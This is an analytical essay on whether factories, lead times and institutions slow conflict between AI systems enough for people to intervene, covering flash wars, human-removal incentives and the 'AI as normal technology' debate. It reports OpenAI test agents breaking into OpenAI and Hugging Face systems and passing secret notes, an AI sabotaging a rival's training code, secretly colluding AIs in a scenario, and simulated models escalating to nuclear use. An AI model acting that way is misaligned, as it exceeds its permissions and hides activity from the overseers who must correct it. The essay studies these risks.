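# Whether physical and industrial bottlenecks slow AI rivalry to a pace humans can follow

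## How to measure the pace of a conflict between AI systems

AI rivalry is competition or conflict in which AI systems choose or carry out much of what each side does. The systems may act for themselves or for the firms and states that run them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome, among parties whose interests partly overlap, in which someone could have done better without anyone else doing worse. This includes wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery.

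In finance, two funds might each hand their trading to an AI agent that sells when prices fall. Each agent's sales lower the price and prompt the other to sell, until one fund runs out of money. Flash crashes, in which automated trading drives prices down and back up within minutes, work in much the same way. In cyber operations, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) gives the example of one developer's AI breaking into a competitor's computers and planting small errors in the code that trains the competitor's next model. For war, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University (UNU) gives an example in UNU's *The Politics of Speed*. One side's AI estimates a 70 percent chance of an enemy attack and takes up a defensive stance. The enemy's AI interprets this as preparation for an attack and reacts, which appears to confirm the first forecast, so the two sides can escalate even if neither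 government wanted a war.

### Why the pace matters

Much of the older writing on AI risk assumed that one system would end up in control of everything, so people would have only one chance to build it properly. A world with several competing AIs seems to leave more room for mistakes. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that if the first powerful system turns out badly, people can learn from it and do better with the second and third.

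The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which one in ten superintelligent AIs shares humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner is friendly. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be friendly, and people might bargain alongside them as small states do inside coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein on balance prefer many AIs to one, though they concede that a long war among AIs could still kill human bystanders.

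Both arguments assume there is enough time to respond. A second attempt is useful only if the first failure unfolds slowly enough for somebody to notice it and build the replacement, and friendly AIs can help only if the unfriendly ones have not already won.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put time at the center of their own model of whether one AI or several will survive. It compares how long the leading AI needs to prepare and launch an attack, how long the runner-up needs to prepare a defense, and how far the runner-up lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

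attack time < lag + defense time.

With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defense time of 3 days, a single winner is nearly certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defense time, the chance of a single winner drops to about 0.3 percent. Both estimates allow a little uncertainty around each figure. The time each AI takes to become dangerous cancels out because it is the same for both sides in the simple model.

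That inequality does not include people, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein deliberately set aside the possibility that humans detect a dangerous AI and disable it. To assess whether humans can keep up, one has to add the time they take to respond to the model.

### Timing a single move

A move is one action by one side, such as a sale, a break-in, a missile launch or the building of a plant. Its timing has three parts.

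- **Time to decide** runs from the moment a system registers a situation to the moment it gives the order. Military writers describe this as part of a decision cycle, or OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act, and then start again.
- **Time to carry out** runs from the order to the finished action.
- **Time to irreversibility** also starts at the order, and ends when nobody can undo the effect.

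The time until an action becomes irreversible can be shorter or much longer than the time until it takes effect. A missile that nobody can recall is irreversible at launch, some minutes before it lands. If an intruder wrecks a firm's database, the firm can still restore it for as long as a clean backup exists.

"Irreversible" needs a threshold, since people can undo a great deal if they are willing to accept the consequences. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control over an AI is extremely costly from cases in which it is impossible. Only the impossible cases are strictly irreversible. The distinction is less clear when regaining control would take the most drastic countermeasures Gruetzemacher describes, which include shutting down power grids, because a government that cannot bring itself to do that has lost the option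 in practice. Many irreversible moves are also trivial, so "decisive" needs its own definition: a decisive move is one after which the losing side cannot recover its position.

The window for intervention is the time between when people can detect a move and when nobody can undo it. People keep up if this window is longer than their institutions take to respond. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of control, which requires that identifiable people be able to stop an action "while intervention can still alter the outcome".

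Governments usually take days to months to respond, and they spend some of that time working out what a signal means. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, saw unauthorized network traffic from AI agents the company was testing. They grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Between May and July the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the definition, people could detect the move about two months before they understood it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against inferring a general ratio from one incident, but they think organizations should record this delay.

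Agreement takes time as well. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played a cabinet during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing, and international negotiations proved too slow to help. An exercise by the American think tank RAND about a robot insurgency supports a similar conclusion. Its players stressed the importance of having plans and capabilities in place before a crisis, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

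Preparation can greatly shorten the time needed to respond. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists hours-long decision times among the reasons why the Cold War's proxy conflicts never became a war between the great powers. Hours were enough, sometimes barely, partly because the two sides could talk and knew each other's nuclear red lines. Stock exchanges have gone further by setting in advance the price falls that halt trading, so nobody has to meet to decide. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic breakers of this kind for accidents among AI systems. Against an AI that is trying to win, he prefers a planned series of escalating measures, because the AI will adapt to whatever it meets.

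Even a person at the controls may not have enough time to catch a machine's mistake. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Hammond and colleagues recount that the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. Although a minute is ample time to press a button, it is probably not much time to work out that the system has made a mistake.

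The test also overstates how effectively people can respond, because any response made before the window closes passes. In practice, an intervention often loses value well before then, and one made in the last hour may save very little. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares this to border closures in a pandemic, which do far more good before the disease has spread.

### A worked example

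The figures below are invented to show how the test works. All times except the time to decide are measured from the order.

| | Automated sell-off | Network intrusion | New chip factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Time to carry out | 10 minutes | 6 hours | 3 years |
| People can detect it after | 2 minutes | 4 hours | 6 months |
| Nobody can undo it after | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 4 years |
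| Window for intervention | 28 minutes | 6 hours | 3.5 years |
| Time institutions need to respond | 3 hours | 2 days | 1 year |
| Do people keep up? | No | No | Yes |

In the first column, an AI dumps bonds to bankrupt a rival fund, and half an hour later the fund's lenders have seized its assets and sold them. In the second, an AI corrupts a competitor's model, and four hours after the corruption is complete, a routine backup overwrites the last clean copy. In the third, an AI orders a chip factory whose first year of output would put its owner too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

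All three decisions take one second, yet the results differ. Suppose that a committee of bankers had spent a week deciding on the sell-off. Once they gave the order the window would still be 28 minutes, and the regulators would still be too late. Speeding up the factory decision to a microsecond would take nothing off the three and a half years. (Slow decisions do have one side effect that helps the other side: committees leak, and a leak lets people detect a move before it starts.)

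Other changes reverse the answers without slowing the attacker's thinking. An exchange that automatically halts trading within five seconds stops the sell-off in time. A competitor that keeps one copy of its model on a disk with no network connection may never reach the point of no return.

Decision speed matters more when each move triggers the next, as in Marwala's example of two military AIs reacting to each other's forecasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crisis takes twenty rounds to become a war. If each round is a change of alert level in software that takes two seconds to decide and one second to carry out, the whole crisis lasts a minute. If an officer takes an hour over each decision instead, it lasts about twenty hours, long enough for the two governments to talk by phone. But if each round requires moving ships for three days, the crisis lasts about 60 days with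 machines deciding and about 61 with officers.

Fast decisions do little to shorten a conflict unless the actions are also fast. Rapid chain reactions used to be mostly a problem for high-frequency trading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will bring them to other settings, for instance when a small price cut by one seller makes a huge number of shopping agents switch to it at once. The people in charge may also keep the largest decisions slow. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), governments will probably want or have to keep humans involved in deciding whether to launch a major cyber operation, which would limit how much AI can speed up the process.

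### Existing stocks and new production

The sell-off and the intrusion use things that already exist, such as money in accounts and computers on a network. So does launching a loaded missile. Building the factory requires things that nobody has made yet, as does any other move that needs new chips, generators, robots or ammunition. These moves are delayed by lead time, the time from ordering something to having it in working use, which is years for chip factories.

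This is the most useful single question to ask about a move, though it sorts moves only roughly. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares ways a leading AI might try to cripple its rivals. In that comparison, a cyberattack is the fastest, while an attack with a biological weapon might take weeks to months to prepare. Buying up the market or gaining political power would probably take longer than a close race allows, since elections are years apart. Institutions can therefore slow a move even when everything physical it requires is available. Adding computing power, electricity and hardware takes months and years. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, which limits how often an AI can improve itself before a close competitor catches up.

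Slow production gives people more time to watch what a rival is building, but it also makes destruction harder to reverse. If an attack wrecks a data center in an afternoon and the replacement takes years, the victim may have lost for good by the time the new one opens.

People disagree about what these numbers would be in a real AI rivalry, and hold broadly three views. On the machine-speed view, which UNU's essay represents, AI cuts decision times from hours to seconds or less, and the conflict escalates before diplomats can respond. On the slow view, factories, power supplies and cautious organizations set the pace, however quickly the AIs think. On the middle view, the AIs settle matters among themselves quickly but take a long time to act on them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario of this kind, in which an American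 AI and a Chinese one secretly join forces within weeks but are still far from being able to take over the world.

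## The view that AI conflict would run faster than people can act

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known case that AI conflict would run faster than people can act. His 2018 Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* starts with the stock market, where trading algorithms compete over microseconds and occasionally cause a flash crash. Regulators contained the problem with automatic trading halts. But "battlefields lack these fail-safes", Scharre wrote, and a flash war, the military equivalent of a flash crash, would be a disaster.

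He has since repeated the argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asked, adding that nobody in a war can call a timeout. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once because every order passes through its computers. Nobody can stop two armies at once in this way, and an army that pauses alone may be shot at while it waits.

Extended from war to AI rivalry in general, the argument goes like this:

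1. Software reacts far faster than people.
2. A side that waits for a human decision loses to a side that doesn't, so each side removes the human.
3. The rivals' systems then interact in ways that neither builder has tested.
4. Software already controls enough money, machinery and weapons to settle the conflict, so nobody has to build a factory first.

### Why a human monitor may not help

It is easy to underestimate how much faster software can act than people. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives the example of two Amazon booksellers who used software to price the same book in 2011. One program charged 0.9963 times the competing price and the other charged 1.270589 times, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27. The programs completed one round a day, so the book took weeks to reach $23.7 million, and one of the sellers eventually noticed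 and switched the program off. Chiodo and Müller calculate that at ten rounds a second, the price of a $20 book would pass $2 million in under five seconds and the GDP of the United States in under twelve.

Real market crashes have lasted tens of minutes, but Chiodo and Müller suspect that a firm would have needed longer than that just to get its response approved.

A monitor can also miss the problem. Developers often don't know which other algorithms are running where theirs will run, and nobody keeps a general list. OpenAI apparently learned that its test agents had hacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face disclosed it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Sometimes the person is part of the loop. For example, a social media user whose feed grows slightly more distressing each week may adjust to it and never see anything to report.

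One of Chiodo and Müller's examples of an unseen problem is model collapse, in which AI models get worse because they learn from other models' output. But Hammond and colleagues noted in the same year that preliminary research suggested this worry was overblown.

### The pressure to remove people

Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked what America should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre compares the advantage of speed to a gunslinger's. If shooting a split second earlier decides who survives, militaries will automate the shot, and others may have to follow. Warships have carried automated missile defenses since at least the 1980s. Once a person switches on the automatic mode, these systems detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

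Credibility is another reason, besides speed, to remove people from decisions about retaliation. Hammond and colleagues point out that a threat is sometimes credible only if no human can call it off. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. A government could hand retaliation to an AI for the same reason, even if it had no particular need for a faster response.

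The best evidence of competitive pressure at work today comes from AI companies, which are handing their own research to AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, explain the incentive with Amdahl's law, an old result in computing. Suppose people keep a share h of the original work and software does the rest s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

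1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If people keep a tenth of the work, the process can run at most ten times faster, however good the software becomes, and if they keep a hundredth, at most a hundred times faster. Keeping people involved therefore sacrifices more speed as the rest of the process gets faster, and removing the last few human steps gives the largest speedup. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for human input, so they would take about a fifth as long without the waiting.

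The companies have responded quickly to this incentive. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Yet Pistillo and colleagues also find that companies have handed over decision-making least. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. The companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI agents will be developing their own successors without people, but so far they have removed people mostly from routine work.

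Whether the same pressure would apply to the largest decisions in a conflict depends on what a side loses by waiting. A ship with a missile seconds away could be destroyed if its crew waits, but a government that takes an extra day to decide on an invasion may lose very little, since its troops need longer than that to get into position. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds that some delay would remain even if governments handed these decisions to superhuman machines, because the people those machines serve have conflicting and partly unstated aims that take time to find out.

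However, the pressure can work even when it isn't justified. The same paper suggests that fear of an adversary delegating decisions to AI may speed up delegation more than any actual advance in what AI can do. This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that governments will automate only where it makes military sense.

### Systems that meet for the first time in a crisis

A company can test its own system as much as it likes. It usually can't test it against a rival's, and an army certainly can't. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of systems. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and forty form 780. (Chiodo and Müller take some comfort from the same arithmetic, because bringing just a tenth of all systems into a public register would cut the number of pairs with both members hidden by 19 percent.)

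Hammond and colleagues describe several ways in which systems that adapt to each other can become unstable even though each works well alone:

- In a feedback loop, each system's output pushes the other further in the same direction, as with the booksellers.
- Learning systems can also chase each other in circles. A standard learning method that reliably finds the best strategy when it learns alone may never settle down when it faces another learner.
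- Chaos means that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes, so that nobody can predict the result. In simple mathematical models it becomes more common as the number of agents grows.
- A phase transition is an abrupt change in how the whole group behaves after a small change from outside, such as the arrival of a few new agents.

Most of this comes from small, abstract games. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. Feedback loops, however, have already caused real damage in markets.

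Experiments with current language models give a mixed picture. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 market scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that simply responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left over. If N traders each have a leftover variance of σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, then the variance of their average is

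(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change the second, which sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at 0.010, against 0.021 for a single model, so even a very large number of these traders would cancel only about half of the variance. More capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no significant difference.

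This last result is worrying for AI rivalry. If two rivals' systems are similar enough, both may misread the same event at the same moment, even if they were built separately. The rivals might overlook this risk if they assume that separately built systems will make different mistakes, so that when one raises a false alarm, the other does not.

But similarity also helped when the models had accurate information. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, prices tracked the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. When every trader received the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors in a market of only AI traders reached five to seven times the baseline. Hammond and colleagues mention another possible benefit of similarity, though it is so far mostly theoretical. An agent that faces a near-copy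 of itself might reason that if it holds back, the copy will too.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew. Deadlines changed their conduct drastically. GPT-5.2 would have seemed passive if tested only in open-ended games, none of which it won. With a time limit, it won 75 percent of its games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons.

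Payne's results come from a small number of games between models whose developers have since released better ones. Because the games were played in turns, they can't show how many minutes a real crisis would last. They do show that a test can be badly misleading if it leaves out the time pressure of a real conflict.

Many studies show a group of AI agents failing without showing that interaction between the agents caused the failure. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on such groups, found that 12 of 36 works included comparisons that could show whether interaction was the cause. Good tests are lacking even where agents are already in use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which gave agents their own machines, email and chat accounts, describes existing safety evaluations as often too constrained to resemble real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*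 (2026) therefore asks companies to test how agents behave together even if each has passed tests on its own.

Such failures often need time to build up, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which is one reason short question-and-answer tests miss them. The build-up can still be fast, because it takes several rounds of interaction between agents, and software can complete many rounds in a minute.

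The obvious remedy is to make the safeguards automatic too. Chiodo and Müller propose shutoffs that trip when a system suddenly becomes much faster or busier than usual. They estimate that a limit of $1 million in trades per minute could have saved Knight Capital, an American firm that was trading about $29 million a minute when a software error ruined it in 2012. Such safeguards have to be simple and quick. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), one safeguard freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for a language model's output.

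Chiodo and Müller stress that a single party with a working shutoff can be enough to end a runaway interaction, as the bookseller did. That is true of accidents, but in a deliberate attack, the side that switches off its systems has surrendered. A commander who sees a sudden burst of activity from the other side may be unable to tell whether it is an accident or an attack, and this seems to me the real reason circuit breakers don't carry over from markets to war.

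### Whether existing systems are enough

Financial trading, battlefield advice and cyberattacks can all be carried out with existing hardware. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. Russian cyberattacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a conflict in cyberspace could unfold within minutes.

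Scharre expects fighting that involves moving physical objects to be slower than the phrase "flash war" suggests. Missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, but he expects an exchange of salvos to last several hours, perhaps ten. A ground invasion would still take at least days. Except in cyberspace, he thinks anything like hyperwar, in which machines fight at a pace that people can't follow, is 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to adopt new technology.

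Speed also doesn't make a move decisive. Prices recover after a flash crash, and a blackout may last only a day. Among existing stockpiles, nuclear weapons are the clearest example of something that could settle a conflict within hours. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical route to total war in which governments program their red lines into fleets of drones. One violation triggers an automated response, which crosses a deeper line on the other side. The escalation continues until almost everyone is dead, an irreversible outcome even though nobody wins.

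Nuclear weapons are also the weapons states have been most reluctant to automate. Very few scholars advocate automating their use, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). American policy requires human control over the decision to use them, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle, and Britain and France have made similar statements. This is a problem for the machine-speed view, because people have kept control of the weapons that could defeat a major power. Automation has gone furthest in trading, missile defense and cyber operations, which would struggle to do so by themselves.

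### The fear of losing control

The same caution may apply more widely, since a general who fears a faster enemy also has reason to fear that his own machines might start a war he didn't want or fight it badly. Scharre reports a strong belief among senior American officers that humans should stay in the loop. His favorite example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. An automated system would have followed its programming.

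One reply is that people can fear losing control and still delegate to AI systems. AI companies continue to do so despite an admission from the industry, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also paid more. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players facing a maximum of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60. The opponent's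 choices mattered more. Seeing a rival choose the unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose it in the next round. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, though the evidence for that was weaker.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these effects in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. Players in a laboratory game also have much less to lose than a government. Still, the results fit what the AI companies are doing and suggest that fear of one's own technology does little to slow development when a rival seems to be ignoring the danger.

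Governments might also lose control even if they keep a person in every decision. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), in *The Machine Beneath*, tell a fictional story in which neither the American nor the Chinese AI may fire a lethal weapon. A fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship at 4:35 in the morning. The Chinese AI automatically readies logistics and power supplies, which the American AI interprets as possible preparation for a strike. At 5:15 American leaders approve a show of force on their AI's advice, and at 5:20 Chinese leaders approve a preemptive attack on their own AI's advice. By 6:24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions. People authorize every lethal step, but they have time only to trust the AI's recommendation, much like the missile-defense crew in Iraq in 2003.

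The story is invented, and real leaders might well refuse such advice. Still, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats relying too heavily on AI judgment in a crisis as a serious danger, especially because adversaries can manipulate today's systems.

If both sides fear losing control, they could agree to keep people in charge and give them enough time to think. But each would struggle to check that the other had complied, whereas the players in the experiment could see each other's last move. Scharre points out that inspectors can count missile silos, but whether a human really makes the decision depends on software and procedures that no state wants to show a rival.

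## The view that the physical world and institutions set the pace

Even if two rivals handed every decision to machines, someone would still have to build, ship, test and approve whatever the machines ordered. People who hold this view argue that these steps take up so much of the time in any serious conflict that faster thinking barely shortens it. Most of them were trying to predict how AI will change the economy, though, and most of their evidence comes from hospitals, factories and offices.

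### Speed limits on invention, application and adoption

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

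On this view, AI progress happens in four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Application turns a method into a product. Adoption is the decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy. Each step has its own speed limit, which is lowest where mistakes would do serious harm.

Adoption is slow partly because complicated models fail in ways that testing doesn't catch. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A tool from Epic, a health-software company, suggests why buyers might prefer them. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One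 of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly revealed the answer. Even where mistakes do less harm, adoption has to wait for firms to reorganize their work. Factories took about 40 years to reorganize in ways that made good use of electricity.

AI is slow to apply when a product has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But that took more than two decades, because safety limited how much driving each round could add. Much of what organizations know is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Some knowledge, such as the effects of a drug or a tax, requires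 experiments on people, which societies won't let anyone scale up quickly.

Invention has limits too, such as scarce hardware and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They expect the benefits and risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are a counterexample, since OpenAI was still testing them.

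The essay also argues that few tasks require superhuman reaction times, and that where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part and people keep control of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs to having a person approve every action. They expect that person either to approve actions without scrutiny or to lose out to a less safe competitor, which is close to what Scharre and others fear.

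### The disagreement with *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*, AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they and the *AI 2027* team keep talking past each other.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers AI self-improvement central to the dispute and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it. They reply that the important bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

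The two camps also mean different things by human ability. Alexander argues that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at forecasting, so an AI could be much better. Narayanan and Kapoor mean the ability of people using the best available tools, including AI, so for them a better AI also makes people more able. That may be a sensible way to measure knowledge, but it's a poor way to measure speed, because an officer with an excellent AI adviser still needs time to read the advice.

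The *AI 2027* team also asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 if AI is a normal technology, and considers it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor offer no scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that social effects don't follow predictably from the technology. Their best evidence is a 2021 forecast of 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that team. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of social change, as Kokotajlo conceded. This supports their caution about scenarios but doesn't favor slow change, because a forecast of decades is also uncertain if nobody can predict how societies will respond.

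Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Narayanan likewise said in his keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity of this kind occurs. But he warned against assuming that self-improvement automatically leads to superintelligence. An AI that tries thousands of small changes to its successor and keeps the ones that work could count as self-improving without matching the creativity of the world's researchers.

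### Slow sectors and scarce complements

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion from the way economies grow. When a sector becomes much more productive, its output gets cheaper and it tends to shrink as a share of the economy. The sectors that improve slowly make up a growing share, and the whole economy comes to grow at their pace.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software and nursing each use half of an economy's labor, and that people want the two in fixed proportions. AI then makes software work a hundred times more productive. By the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, total output rises by a factor of

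1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98,

and nursing now uses 99 percent of the labor. A second hundredfold improvement in software would raise output by only about 1 percent more. (The effect is weaker if people are willing to buy more software and less nursing.)

New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026) reproduces the summary of a keynote in which Cowen argued that "human bottlenecks" would hold economic growth to about 2.5 percent a year with AI, compared with about 2 percent without it. At those rates, an economy doubles in about 28 years instead of 35.

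However, average growth is a poor guide to the pace of conflict. A government at war can neglect slow-improving sectors such as nursing and put its resources into whatever improves fastest. It can make a particular move only as fast as the slowest thing that move requires.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considered that question in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", by which he meant how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. His comparison, which Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, is that hiring more pilots doesn't help much if you have run out of planes. Amodei listed five limits:

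- Experiments take time, however clever the person or machine that designed them.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. Nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, to borrow an example from Narayanan.
- People have laws and may resist, and nobody can remove them from some processes.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei predicted that, even with these limits, AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, though he was very skeptical that it could compress 100 years into one. Cowen replied on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that human imperfections and legal constraints would slow progress more than Amodei expected.

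In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. He repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI, which works at 10 to 100 times human speed but may be slowed by the physical world or by other software. He now took less comfort from those limits. He argued that an AI without a body could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, and that it may not need a body at all, since people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. He thought that millions of such AIs would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to.

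This change is partly because the 2024 essay was about benefits and the 2026 essay is about dangers. The two essays are still compatible, because curing a disease requires new experiments, whereas an AI could do much of the work of seizing power with existing machines, networks and people.

### What the view implies for rivalry

An AI may design a new missile in a few hours, but it and its opponent must both then wait for parts, flight tests and permission to build. Suppose a weapons program takes people 10 months to design and another 50 months to test, authorize and build. An AI that works a hundred times faster finishes the design in three days and the whole program in just over 50 months. A rival AI ten times faster still would finish less than three days sooner, and a rival with no AI would finish only about 10 months later.

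On these numbers, a huge lead in intelligence gives only a modest lead in time, and everyone has about four years to notice what is being built. Removing the last person from the design process also gains very little, so there is less pressure to do it. This reasoning does not apply to weapons that already exist, such as missiles in silos.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition pushes everyone toward recklessness. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and became the most successful. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They add that countries mostly suffer the consequences of their own accidents. This is why there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power, where accidents caused a powerful backlash in many countries.

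Customers and regulators punished the careless car companies, but a war has no customers or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has dynamics of its own. Their argument is the best-developed case for a slow pace, but it has a serious gap when applied to rivalry because it doesn't cover the conflicts in which a fast pace would matter most.

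### Actors that ignore the rules

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of their argument about adoption and says they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted", and that institutions can behave very differently under pressure. AI companies in a race have a reason to tolerate errors that would put off an ordinary business. The American military already uses AI widely, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its best model for "all lawful purposes".

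The same objection applies with more force to an actor that ignores rules altogether. A hospital is slow to adopt AI because it has to answer for its mistakes. An AI that breaks into a bank doesn't need a license or retrained staff, and it may not need to be very reliable. Narayanan's keynote points out that an agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time at all of them. The unpredictable agent is nearly useless to a hospital, but it might be good enough for an intruder that can keep trying, at least until a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

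Breaking rules removes only some of Amodei's limits. It gets rid of most legal delays, except where the rule-breaker needs the cooperation of people who still obey the law. A rule-breaker can also steal other people's data and skip tests meant to protect bystanders. But it still has to fly a new missile to find out whether it works, and it can't make chaotic systems predictable or change the laws of physics. A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but an attacker that needs an unknown shortcut is in a much weaker position than one that only needs to break a law.

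### The defenders' answer

The journalist Derek Thompson raised a similar worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but was far more pessimistic about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and conceded the central point, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption.

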